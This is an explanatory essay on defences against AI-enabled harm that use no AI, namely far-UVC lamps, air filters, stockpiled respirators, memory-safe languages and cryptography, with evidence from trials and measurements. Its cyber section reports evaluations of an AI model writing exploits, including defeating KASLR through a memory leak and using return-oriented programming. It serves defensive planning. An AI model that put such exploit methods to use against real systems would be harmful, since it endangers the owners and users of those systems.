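# Defences that do not depend on AI: what they protect, whether they avoid the dual-use problem, and what they miss

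## Why some defences are built without AI

Several defences against AI-enabled harm contain no AI. Far-UVC lamps fill a room with ultraviolet light of about 200 to 235 nanometres, which inactivates airborne microbes but barely penetrates skin and eyes. Stockpiled respirators filter the air a person breathes. Memory-safe programming languages stop a program from reading or writing memory it isn't permitted to access, which prevents a large class of software flaws. Cryptography makes data unreadable to anyone without the key, and tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules use secret keys without releasing them.

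Respirators and ciphers are far older than modern AI, but the practice of grouping such defences and asking funders to pay for them together is newer. It comes from the worry that AI will help people make pathogens or break into computers. Defenders could use AI too, but work that makes an AI system better at defending tends to make it better at attacking. Supporters of AI-free defences argue that a lamp or a compiler does not have this problem.

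### The dual-use problem

A technology is dual-use when it can serve attackers as well as defenders. Software security is an unusually well-documented case. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to do this. They write that the ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which made the model substantially better at both patching flaws and exploiting them.

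Someone who repairs a flaw has to work out which inputs reach it and what the program then does wrong, and an attacker needs the same knowledge. For a while, though, models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They ran the test without the browser's sandbox, the outer layer that confines a hijacked page, so the 181 successes are not 181 ways into a real Firefox. The difference between the two models is still very large. Epoch AI, an outside research group, reviewed the evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) and also found a big jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses in code.

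Anthropic dealt with the problem by giving the model first to selected companies and open-source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before similar models spread. The model's ability to write exploits was a primary reason for restricting access, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). This head start lasts only until other developers catch up.

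Researchers disagree about what happens after that. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run, citing the precedent of fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input and watch for crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers at first, as people had feared, but later became a standard part of securing open-source software. The think tank IAPS warns in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) that defenders cannot keep pace, because attackers have stronger incentives to automate and fewer obstacles. The history of fuzzers gives some support to the long-run forecast but doesn't show when defenders would come out ahead, and Carlini and colleagues themselves expect a "tumultuous" transition in which attackers may have the advantage. Defences that work regardless of who has the better model would be most valuable during that transition.

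### Choosing which technologies to speed up

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument for funding defence selectively in *Existential Risks* (2002), long before language models. He argued that a ban on a commercially attractive technology will be violated, and that with some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so they should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. This strategy is called differential technology development. For biotechnology, Bostrom wanted to delay biological weapons and promote vaccines, drugs, sensors, diagnostics and "protective gear", which includes respirators.

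Twenty years later Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development* (2022), turned the idea into a principle for governments and research funders. They modelled it on climate policy, in which states promoted low-emission technologies ahead of dirtier ones. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), divides the technologies worth advancing into defensive, safety and substitute technologies. A far-UVC lamp is plainly defensive, while a memory-safe language seems to fit better as a substitute, since programmers adopt it in place of a riskier language. The principle is useful only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude only that both are sometimes possible.

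Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls his programme "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin, 2025, *d/acc*). It favours tools that protect better than they destroy, and that do so without anyone having to assume that good people, or good AIs, are in charge. An AI-run defence has trouble meeting the second condition because it protects people only while the model and whoever controls it act in their interest, whereas air filtering does not require that trust. Buterin also relies on secure hardware, sandboxing and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. He argues that many such projects need public-goods funding because they benefit everyone and give nobody a central point of control to charge for.

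None of this amounts to a rule against AI. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up, because it would help with the other risks. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people would now count such work as defensive, and shows that the label is hard to apply even to vaccines, which an aggressor can withhold. Buterin is happy to use present-day AI to build other technologies. The phrase "defensive acceleration" also has a second meaning, close to the opposite of AI-free defence. Moulange uses it in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* for the deliberate use of advanced AI to improve safety and security.

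Anyone who prefers to leave AI out therefore needs a further premise, that progress in AI helps attackers at least as much as defenders. How much this matters depends on who is already ahead. Bostrom called advances that help both sides equally "neutral" for security, at least when no particular country gains from them. Moulange wants more AI in biodefence but gives a good reason to doubt that equal help is enough in biology. AI tools that design proteins help with vaccines and pathogens about equally, but a pathogen copies itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver each dose of vaccine. An attacker can choose one of more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect humans and keep trying until stopped, while defenders have to cover the whole range. Equal help therefore leaves defenders behind, and perhaps facing more attackers.

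### The removal test

"Without AI" is a loose description, since AI may have helped to design a lamp or write a compiler. A stricter test is whether the AI is load-bearing, meaning that the defence would stop protecting if the AI were removed. The answer can differ between designing, building and operating a defence, so each stage needs a separate test.

A far-UVC lamp can work without AI even if AI helped to make it. Engineers might use one AI model to design its optical filter, and the factory might use another to inspect finished bulbs. Without them, the next generation of lamps could take longer to design and each lamp could cost more to make. Lamps already installed would be unaffected, because they need electricity and occasional replacement but don't need a model to recognise the microbe.

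An AI intrusion detector learns what normal activity on a network looks like and raises an alarm when something departs from it. Even if people designed it and wrote the code around the model by hand, it depends on AI in operation, because the alarms stop if the model is switched off. The model also gives attackers another target, since an intrusion that the model classifies as normal raises no alarm. As attackers change their methods, the detector has to change too, which puts its owners back in a contest between their models and the attackers'.

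Many defences depend partly on AI. Carlini and colleagues advise security teams to let models sort alerts, summarise events and hunt for intruders, because most teams could not hire enough people to handle the expected volume. Without the models, people would read fewer of the alerts, so the protection would weaken but not disappear. Dependence can also grow over time. If a model writes a program's patches and is then withdrawn, the finished patches keep working, but a person has to fix the next flaw. A defence that used AI only for design and building can therefore come to rely on it over months, if the threat keeps changing and people cannot keep up.

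A single plan can also combine layers that depend on AI with layers that don't. Buterin imagines a city in 2042 where air filtering slows an epidemic for everybody, while a personal AI assistant guides someone with an immune condition to the venues with the safest air. Without the assistant, that person would lose a layer of protection, but the filters would still work for the whole city.

The test measures only dependence on AI, not who benefits from a defence. A tool that uses no AI might still be useful to an attacker.

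### What a barrier can rest on

Respirators and ultraviolet lamps work by physical processes, so they can protect against an attack without an AI model to detect it. Fibres trap particles and ultraviolet light damages microbes at rates that no amount of computing changes. An attacker can still release a larger quantity or choose a route that does not go through the air.

In a memory-safe language, the compiler, which turns a programmer's text into machine instructions, enforces a rule. It either rejects code that breaks the rule or inserts a check that catches the violation while the program runs. *Linux Kernel Self-Protection* (Cook, 2017) gives bounds checking as an example. If a program confirms that every position it looks up in a list is inside the list, an attacker cannot exploit a position outside it. The guarantee does not cover code where programmers have switched the rule off, and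 Mythos Preview found a flaw in one such passage.

Cryptography offers less certain protection. A cipher relies on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that some mathematical problem takes too long to solve. Carlini and colleagues relied on a similar assumption in their report. To show that they held descriptions of unpatched flaws without revealing them, they published a hash of each document, a short fingerprint computed from its text, and trusted that nobody could work back from the hash to the contents. If someone disproves such an assumption, everyone who relies on it loses the protection at once.

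The weakest basis for a defence is friction, which makes an attack slower or more tedious without making any step of it impossible. Software owners have long relied on friction in the days after a patch comes out. The patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so machines without it are safe only until someone writes an exploit, which used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The model picked out 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. Of the two exploits the researchers describe in detail, one took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the other took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

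One argument for building defences without AI is that protections which work mainly through friction may become considerably weaker against attackers who have AI models, while hard barriers keep their value. A hard barrier stops an attack because some step the attacker needs is impossible or infeasible. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Tedious work deters people, who get bored and have to be paid, but it hardly hinders a model that can run in many copies at once. Repeated attempts don't get a model past an impossible step.

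The evidence for hard barriers is weaker than the evidence against friction. Mythos Preview found kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues credit Linux's layered defences, but these include both hard barriers and friction, so the failure does not show which kind stopped the model. In April 2026, the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Both results concern only one model, and later models may do better.

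Carlini and colleagues name two hard barriers, but the same report explains how Mythos Preview got round one of them, kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR). KASLR places the kernel at a random location in memory, so that an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know where to aim. The model used a second flaw, which let it read memory, to find the location, and then aimed the write. In one exploit it read eight bytes, one at a time, from a table at a fixed address. Together the bytes gave the address of a known kernel routine, from which the model calculated the kernel's starting point by subtraction.

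The Linux kernel's own documentation classifies KASLR differently. Its *Kernel Self-Protection* page lists KASLR under "probabilistic defenses", which an attacker overcomes by learning enough about the running system, and gives read-only memory as its example of a deterministic protection. Cook makes the same distinction, and adds that a wrong guess may crash the target, which defenders are likely to notice. The Anthropic researchers may have called KASLR a hard barrier because this makes repeated guessing a poor way to beat it. But KASLR is better described as a secret, because a leaked address defeats it immediately, and a model that is good at finding flaws will also be good at finding leaks.

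Their other example, W^X, has a stronger claim to being a hard barrier. It prevents any region of memory from being both writable and executable, so an attacker cannot write new instructions there and run them. But attackers can compromise the machine without breaking this rule by stringing together fragments of code already on it. This technique is called return-oriented programming, and Mythos Preview used it in one of its attacks. Even a hard barrier blocks only the step it was built to block, and an attacker may not need that step.

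The argument for building defences without AI therefore depends on whether leaving out the AI removes the dual-use problem, or whether attackers can use these tools too. It also depends on what remains unprotected even if every lamp, mask, compiler and key works as intended.

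## Far-UVC lamps and indoor air

A pathogen made with AI's help still has to reach people. If it travels through indoor air, an ultraviolet lamp on the ceiling can inactivate much of it before people breathe it in. Researchers have measured very large drops in live airborne microbes under these lamps, but they know much less about how many infections the lamps prevent.

### How the light works

Most far-UVC lamps contain krypton and chlorine. An electric discharge makes the gases combine briefly into krypton chloride, which gives off light at 222 nanometres as it breaks up. The lamps also emit a little light at longer wavelengths, which penetrate further into the body, so lamps meant for occupied rooms have a filter that removes most of it.

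Germicidal ultraviolet is much older than far-UVC. *The Impact of UVC Light on Indoor Air Chemistry* (Carter, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) traces its use against measles in schools back to 1937. Conventional lamps emit at 254 nanometres, which burns skin and inflames the eyes, so installers have to keep the light off people by aiming it across the top of the room, enclosing it in a box that air passes through, or switching it on only when the room is empty. Far-UVC can shine on the people in a room, so it can treat the air between them.

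This is possible because far-UVC penetrates only a short distance. Welch, Buonanno and colleagues explained in *Far-UVC light* (2018) that biological material absorbs it so strongly that it cannot get through the dead outer layer of skin, but bacteria and viruses are about a micrometre across or less, small enough for the light to reach their insides. Far-UVC also seems to kill viruses differently from light at 254 nanometres, which mainly damages their genetic material directly. At around 220 nanometres, viruses lose infectivity faster than absorption by their genetic material can explain, according to Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024), in *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*. The likely reason is that the virus's proteins absorb the light and pass the energy to the RNA or DNA beside them.

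Installers work to exposure limits set by two bodies, and the limits differ widely. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) allows 23 millijoules per square centimetre over eight hours at 222 nanometres. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) allows 160 for the eyes and about 480 for the skin. *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025) converts these doses into steady intensities of 0.8, 5.5 and 16.6 microwatts per square centimetre. A room lit to the ACGIH eye limit can therefore have about seven times as much far-UVC light as one lit to the ICNIRP limit.

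### Counting in air changes

Engineers express the effect of a lamp in equivalent air changes per hour (eACH), the ventilation rate that would remove live microbes from the air equally fast. This lets them compare lamps with fans and filters. Suppose that ventilation replaces the air *V* times an hour, that the lamp provides *U* eACH, and that the air in the room mixes well. If the source of microbes has gone, the live concentration after *t* hours is

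*C*(*t*) = *C*(0) × exp(−(*V* + *U*)*t*).

More often, an infected person is still in the room, breathing out microbes. The concentration then settles at the level where removal balances supply. If the person adds microbes at a rate *S* per unit volume, that level is *S*/*V* with the lamp off and *S*/(*V* + *U*) with it on, so the lamp cuts the steady concentration by the fraction *U*/(*U* + *V*).

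The first test of far-UVC at room scale followed this second case. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022) released the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* continuously into a sealed chamber of 32 cubic metres. Fresh air entered at 0.027 cubic metres a second, or three air changes an hour. They let the concentration stabilise for an hour, sampled the air for 50 minutes, then switched on the lamps and sampled for another 50 minutes.

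With five lamps at the highest setting, the live concentration fell by 98.4%. That corresponds to 184 eACH, since 184/(184 + 3) is 0.984. The uncertainty range is wide, from 128 to 322 eACH, because when the reduction is near 100%, a tiny change in it changes the eACH a lot. At a lower setting, which Eadie and colleagues based on the international limit, the concentration fell by 92.0%, or 35 eACH. At a tenth of that brightness, five lamps reduced it by only 29%.

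The speed of the fall also fits the model. At 35 eACH plus ventilation, the concentration should get within 1% of its new level in about 11 minutes, and at 184 eACH in about three. Eadie and colleagues saw it settle in under 15 minutes at the lower rate and under five at the higher, though they could sample only every five minutes.

The percentage reduction depends on the room as much as on the lamp. The table applies *U*/(*U* + *V*) to rooms with different ventilation. Its first two rows use the 6.2 and 15.5 eACH that Eadie and colleagues calculate for small and large portable air filters in their chamber.

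| Device | eACH | Reduction at 1 air change an hour | At 3 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small portable filter | 6.2 | 86% | 67% | 38% |
| Large portable filter | 15.5 | 94% | 84% | 61% |
| Five lamps, lower setting | 35 | 97% | 92% | 78% |
| Five lamps, highest setting | 184 | 99.5% | 98.4% | 95% |

Lamps and filters both make the most difference in poorly ventilated rooms. The returns diminish quickly, as going from 92% to 98.4% took five times as many equivalent air changes per hour (eACH).

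The 98.4% result came from a room with very high far-UVC exposure. Someone standing directly under a lamp for eight hours would have received 415 millijoules per square centimetre at a height of 1.7 metres. That is within the American limit for skin but well over the limit for eyes, although a person looking straight ahead gets less light in the eyes than an upward-facing meter records. The average dose across the room was 78, more than three times the international limit of 23. The 92% setting is a better guide to what a cautious installer could achieve. At that setting, the dose under a lamp was 26.5, slightly over the international limit, and the average was about 4. Eadie and colleagues point out that the limits apply to the average dose a person receives while moving about, which would have allowed lamps five times brighter.

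If the lamps cut the airborne concentration of a pathogen by 98.4%, an attacker would have to release about 60 times as much to reach the same concentration as in a room without them. That is a serious obstacle for an attacker who is short of material, but one with enough could still overcome it. A contagious pathogen also has to keep spreading after its release, and there is a limit to how much of it each infected person breathes out.

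### An occupied room

Sealed-chamber tests don't include people moving around, and releasing a virus into an occupied office would be unethical, so Buonanno and colleagues tested far-UVC in a room where a virus was already present. Laboratory mice commonly carry mouse norovirus, which does not infect people, and the virus gets into the air when staff at Columbia University empty used cages. The researchers installed four far-UVC fixtures in the ceiling of a cage-cleaning room, ran them in alternate weeks for four months, and collected 20 air samples while staff worked. Airborne infectious virus was 99.8% lower with the lamps on (95% confidence interval 98.2 to 99.9%).

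Converting this percentage into eACH gives implausible numbers. With the room's 36 air changes an hour, the formula gives 14,800 eACH, which Buonanno and colleagues reject because the air in the room mixed badly. Correcting for the worst mixing that engineers usually assume lowers the estimate to 1,480, with an interval from 200 to 3,600.

Bench experiments suggest a much smaller reduction. The same team had measured how quickly 222-nanometre light inactivates mouse norovirus in a small flow chamber. At the average brightness they modelled for the cage-cleaning room, 0.82 microwatts per square centimetre, the bench rate is equivalent to about 7 equivalent air changes an hour (eACH). With ventilation already providing 36 air changes an hour, the lamps should have cut the virus by about 16%, or by about two-thirds even with the mixing correction.

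The chamber study has a similar mismatch. Buonanno and colleagues calculate that reaching 184 eACH should have taken an average of about 42 microwatts per square centimetre, but the chamber averaged under 3. They suggest that virus may be easier to kill in particles tumbling through turbulent air than in the smooth flow of the bench device, and that particles from mouse bedding may differ from those a nebuliser makes. The light may also have kept reaching virus already caught on the sampler's filter during the 40-minute collection.

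Until someone explains the gap, the bench figures are the safer basis for planning. Even on those figures, far-UVC looks useful against the viruses that matter most. Mouse norovirus is unusually resistant and needs about nine times the dose that influenza does for a 90% kill. At the intensity used in the Columbia room, the bench rates are equivalent to about 37 eACH for a common-cold coronavirus and 59 for influenza. In a room with three air changes an hour, far-UVC at those rates would cut live virus by 92% and 95%.

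### Why 98% fewer microbes need not mean 98% fewer infections

People can also catch infections in rooms without lamps. In a trial of far-UVC in Nova Scotia care homes, residents spend three to four hours a day in the areas with lamps, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*. If their risk were spread evenly over the day, lamps that stopped all transmission in those areas would prevent 12 to 17% of infections. The real share is probably higher because residents meet more people at lunch than in their bedrooms, although staff can also carry infections from one bedroom to the next.

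The model also assumes that microbes mix into the room's air before anyone inhales them. But two people talking face to face inhale each other's breath within seconds. In five seconds, a lamp providing 184 eACH inactivates about 23% of the microbes in the air it shines through, and one providing 35 eACH inactivates about 5%. The lamps therefore protect people much less at close range, where they inhale the most microbes. However, far-UVC does reach this air, unlike upper-room lamps and filters in the corner.

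The risk of infection also doesn't rise in proportion to dose. A common model puts the chance of infection at 1 − exp(−*d*), where *d* is the dose in units chosen so that one unit infects 63% of people. For someone who would have inhaled a tenth of a unit, a 98% cut in dose reduces the risk by almost 98%. Someone who would have inhaled five units, perhaps during a long shift beside a very infectious patient, would almost certainly have been infected. A 98% cut still leaves that person with a risk of about 10%, and a 92% cut leaves a risk of about 33%.

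Some microbes also travel on hands, surfaces or food, which lamps treat partly or not at all.

However, preventing one infection also prevents the later infections it would have led to. If each case would otherwise infect 1.5 others on average, cutting transmission by 40% lowers that number to 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. Lamps throughout a city might therefore do more good than the same lamps in a few buildings whose occupants keep catching infections elsewhere, an effect that a trial in a handful of care homes cannot measure.

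### Trials in care homes

Conventional ultraviolet performed very well in one experiment, under conditions that avoid most of these difficulties. Eadie and colleagues cite the experiment, by Escombe and others, in which guinea pigs breathed air from a ward of tuberculosis patients. Infection occurred in 35% of the animals without ultraviolet protection and 9.5% of those whose air had passed through a ward with upper-room lamps. The guinea pigs could catch the disease only from the ward air, and the protected animals breathed treated air the whole time.

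*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports the PETRA trial, in which four care homes in South Australia each divided their communal areas into two zones. One zone had its ultraviolet appliances on for six weeks while the other had them off, and then they swapped. This continued for seven cycles between August 2021 and November 2023. The appliances were conventional germicidal units, not far-UVC lamps, and were mounted on walls and ceilings to treat air as it circulated past. The trial excluded bedrooms, partly to avoid disturbing residents.

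Residents had 248 respiratory infections in the control periods and 227 with the appliances on. The rate ratio was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.09), so the result is compatible with anything from 23% fewer infections to 9% more. Shoubridge and colleagues then ran an unplanned analysis of how infections built up week by week, which showed a statistically significant 12.2% reduction. But it used the same 475 infections and deserves less weight than the planned analysis.

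The trial could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit. It was designed to detect a halving of infections, which was a lot to expect from treating communal areas alone, and residents and staff moved freely between lit and unlit zones. Pandemic restrictions also stopped the researchers from sampling the air, so nobody knows how much live virus the appliances removed. Michael Klompas, a Harvard medical researcher quoted in Facilities Dive, concluded that the data on air cleaning so far "show a limited impact on preventing infections". That is fair for conventional ultraviolet in shared spaces, but it leaves open what far-UVC would do, particularly in bedrooms.

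A Danish trial did test far-UVC in bedrooms as well as common rooms, but with a much weaker design. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, followed 635 residents of 12 care homes for six months. Ten homes continued as usual, one had lamps in its common rooms, and one had them in both common rooms and bedrooms. After adjusting for age, residents of the home with lamps only in common rooms had 88% fewer hospital-treated infections than residents of the ten homes without lamps (rate ratio 0.12, interval 0.04 to 0.34). Residents of the home that also had lamps in bedrooms had 31% fewer (rate ratio interval 0.23 to 2.07).

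An 88% fall is hard to believe, because it is far more than lamps in common rooms should achieve and the home with more lamps did worse. The researchers did not assign homes at random, and with only one home in each lamp group, no statistical method can separate the effect of the lamps from everything else about that home. The home with the best result cleaned its common rooms every day, which only a tenth of the comparison homes did. The count of infections also included urinary tract infections, which a patient's own bacteria often cause. At least one author is affiliated with UV Medico, which makes the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and say that the pattern suggests bias or chance. The trial is a reason to run a randomised one, but it provides little evidence of how well the lamps work.

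The Nova Scotia trial, PRiVII, randomised 550 residents of three homes. The control group had matching lights without far-UVC, so that neither staff nor residents would know which they had. The trial finished in May 2025, according to the registry entry for *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly*, but its results do not appear to have been published. A modest effect would not be surprising, since the lamps are only in common areas.

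A larger French trial is testing ultraviolet devices in the communal areas of 12 nursing homes. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes 848 devices that all look switched on, though some have a hidden filter that blocks the ultraviolet. Each home has one winter with working devices and one without, and the second winter ended in April 2026. The team is also measuring microbes in the air and on surfaces, which PETRA could not do. But the researchers chose the trial's size, as in PETRA, by assuming a 50% fall in infections. If the true benefit is nearer 10 or 15%, this trial could well be inconclusive too.

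### Ozone and long exposure

Light below 242 nanometres splits oxygen molecules, and the atoms join other oxygen molecules to form ozone, which irritates the lungs. Ozone then reacts with vapours from cleaning products and scents, and some of the resulting compounds condense into fine particles. It also reacts with skin and other surfaces. In a simulated classroom, Carter and colleagues found that these reactions released compounds such as nonanal and decanal.

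The highest measured ozone concentrations come from chambers with hardly any fresh air. Carter and colleagues cite one sealed chamber in which a far-UVC lamp produced about 22 parts per billion of ozone an hour, and the concentration reached 80 after four hours. Rooms in use have ventilation, carpets and walls, all of which remove ozone. Hosseini Narouei and colleagues tested lamps in a small conference room at Columbia with 1.3 air changes an hour, using the lounge outside for comparison. Four lamps, more than the room needed for disinfection, raised ozone by 5 to 10 parts per billion. Background ozone in the office suite varied between 2 and 20 parts per billion over a day, mostly because of ozone from outdoors.

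With one lamp, the number the manufacturer recommends for a room of that size, they report no significant change in ozone, though their averages suggest a small increase. With the lamp off, the conference room had 3.4 parts per billion less ozone than the lounge, and the difference shrank to 0.6 with it on. Fine particles did not change measurably with one lamp. With four, the particle count rose by 16%, but that comes from one experiment and could be chance.

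Ventilation removes ozone as well as microbes. When a lamp produces ozone steadily, the concentration settles at the production rate divided by the removal rate. If a lamp produces 22 parts per billion an hour, as in the sealed chamber, and surfaces remove ozone at a rate equal to two air changes an hour, a room with 0.8 air changes an hour would gain about 8 parts per billion and a room with three would gain about 4. Ozone therefore builds up most in the stuffy rooms where lamps help most. Carter and colleagues want researchers to weigh the long-term harm from this pollution against the infections prevented, but the number prevented is so uncertain that this is difficult. In the meantime, it is sensible to use no more light than disinfection requires.

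The evidence on skin and eyes is reassuring for short exposures, but there is little of it for long ones. Volunteers have shown no acute skin reactions to properly filtered lamps, though Carter and colleagues note that looking straight at one can irritate the eyes. Buonanno and colleagues cite a study in which mice exposed for 66 weeks did not develop skin cancer as a result. In one of the few long studies of people, six ophthalmologists worked under far-UVC for about 6.7 hours a week for a year and had no ill effects. Six people are too few to detect an uncommon harm. If the lamps injured one person in ten, a group of six would have no injuries about half the time. Their exposure was also low, at 6.4 millijoules per square centimetre over eight hours, and a care-home resident could spend many more hours a week under a lamp.

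Carter and colleagues cite work by Ong and others which found that, in cells, far-UVC caused much less of the DNA damage typical of sunlight than 254-nanometre light did, but more double-strand breaks, in which both strands of the DNA break. The light has to reach living cells to cause this damage, and very little of it does in intact skin. Exposing millions of people for a few decades would still be new, and health agencies would need to monitor the health of some of them.

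### Filters, vapours and improvised clean rooms

Filtration avoids both ozone and ultraviolet exposure. A high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter catches nearly all the particles that pass through it, so its eACH is the volume of air it cleans in an hour divided by the volume of the room. The physics is better established than that of far-UVC, but the largest care-home trial found no evidence that filters reduced respiratory infections. Alastair Hay and colleagues gave portable filters to about half of more than 90 English homes over three winters, and concluded that the evidence is insufficient to justify buying them (*High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, 2026).

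Critics have a good explanation for the result. The joint interview study, *Lessons learned from using high efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filtration units*, reports that the team asked staff to run the filters on a quiet setting, which delivered 160 cubic metres of clean air an hour in communal rooms. Two air-quality scientists, Joseph Allen and Linsey Marr, independently estimated for CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* that this gave one or two air changes an hour, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends five. In a room that already had three air changes an hour, one or two more would cut airborne microbes by 25 to 40% while the filter was on. The filters were often off. Some residents switched them off, one to save electricity, and a home counted as compliant if its filters ran at least a fifth of the time.

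The trial shows that noisy air filters on the floor fail when nobody makes sure they are running, but it does not show that filtering itself doesn't work. Ceiling lamps are silent and harder to tamper with, though the Danish researchers still found a few unplugged. Filters in a building's ventilation ducts would also avoid the problem, if the fans can push enough air through them.

Glycol vapour is a less familiar alternative that researchers first studied in the 1940s. A device evaporates a little triethylene or propylene glycol, which condenses on airborne droplets and inactivates the microbes inside. The vapour needs no line of sight, and the equipment can be as simple as a fog machine, so a building could start using it quickly in an emergency. How well it works depends on humidity and on keeping enough vapour in the air, so protection stops when the glycol runs out. People in the room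 inhale the chemical while the device runs, so the long-term safety concern is the lungs, rather than the skin and eyes as with far-UVC.

In a severe pandemic, a household might give up on treating shared air and try to keep one room clean. If leaks replace the room's air *L* times an hour and a filter cleans it *F* times an hour, the pathogen concentration inside settles at *L*/(*L* + *F*) of the concentration outside the room. A large portable filter cleaning 500 cubic metres an hour in a 32-cubic-metre room gives an *F* of about 15.5. If tape around the door and windows limits leakage to half an air change an hour, the concentration inside is about 3% of that outside. With three air changes an hour, it is 16%.

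That is good protection for cheap equipment, as long as the power stays on and nobody inside is infected. The occupants cannot seal the room completely, because it needs fresh air to keep carbon dioxide down. They also lose the protection when they leave, so anyone who goes out to work or fetch food needs a respirator.

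## Stockpiled respirators

A respirator cleans only the air that its wearer breathes, but it protects that person anywhere, including in buildings with no lamps or filters. In a severe pandemic, a country would need millions of respirators for the people who keep the power on and deliver food. How respirators filter air is well understood, but it is much less certain that they would fit or that workers would have them in time.

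Engineers rate a respirator by its protection factor, the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by the concentration inside. At a factor of 10, the wearer inhales a tenth of the particles they would without the mask.

### Filters and leaks

The filter catches particles when they touch its fibres, although the gaps between the fibres are much wider than a virus. Larger particles are too heavy to follow the air around a fibre, so they run into it. Air molecules knock the smallest particles about, and they drift into fibres by chance. Particles in between, roughly 0.1 to 0.3 micrometres across, get through most easily, and manufacturers charge the fibres electrically to attract them. Influenza viruses are about 0.1 micrometres across and, according to the National Academies, are filtered as this standard theory predicts, although the droplets that carry them vary widely in size.

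An N95, the usual disposable respirator in American hospitals, has to stop at least 95% of test particles near the size that is hardest to filter. Elastomeric respirators are reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters, which often stop 99.97%.

The filter has no effect on air that comes in around the edge of the mask. If *L* is the share of inhaled air that leaks in and *p* is the share of particles that the filter lets through, then

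protection factor = 1 / (*L* + (1 − *L*)*p*).

If a respirator's filter lets through 1% of particles and 10% of the air leaks in around it, the protection factor is about 9. A perfect filter would raise it only to 10, but cutting the leak to 1% with the original filter would raise it to about 50.

*Elastomeric Respirators for COVID-19* explains that surgical masks protect least because they fit loosely and air passes around them. An elastomeric respirator presses a soft rim against the face. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024) describes a meeting at which an expert attributed this respirator's advantage over the N95 to smaller leaks, not to a better filter. A powered air-purifying respirator (PAPR) uses a battery-driven fan to blow filtered air into a hood or mask, so air tends to leak out instead of in.

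To measure fit, a technician counts particles inside the mask and in the room while the wearer talks, bends over and turns their head. The ratio of the room count to the mask count is called the fit factor, and US rules require at least 100 for an N95 or an elastomeric half-mask, which covers the nose and mouth. In a cheaper test, the wearer puts on a hood filled with sweet or bitter mist, and the mask fails if they can taste it. Either result applies only to that wearer and that mask model, and a mask that passed can leak once the wearer has a few days' stubble.

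### Comparing the four types

The table compares the protection that advocates of stockpiling expect with the protection factors that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assigns for workplace use. OSHA deliberately sets these factors low enough that nearly every trained and fitted wearer should reach them.

| Type | Factor advocates expect | OSHA's assigned factor | Price | Reuse | Shelf life |
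|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | None | $0.05–0.10 | Single use | Varies |
| N95 | 10–100 | 10 | $0.50–1 | Limited, because the fit loosens | Typically 5 years |
| Elastomeric half-mask | 100–1,000 or more | 10 | $20–80 | Thousands of shifts | Often 10 years for the mask, 5 for filters |
| Powered respirator | About 10,000 | 25–1,000 | $600–2,500 | Yes, with charged batteries | Varies by part |

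Other sources broadly support the prices. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* puts an elastomeric respirator at $20 to $40 and an N95 at about $1. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, assume a powered respirator costs $1,000 to $2,000.

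The protection factors don't agree nearly as well, partly because they measure different things. A fit factor comes from a few minutes of testing on someone wearing the mask correctly, while OSHA's number has to hold for almost everybody through a working day. OSHA also gives N95s and elastomeric half-masks the same factor of 10, although elastomerics usually seal better, so 10 probably understates the protection from a good elastomeric. But someone planning to equip millions of people who have never worn a respirator should not count on 100 either.

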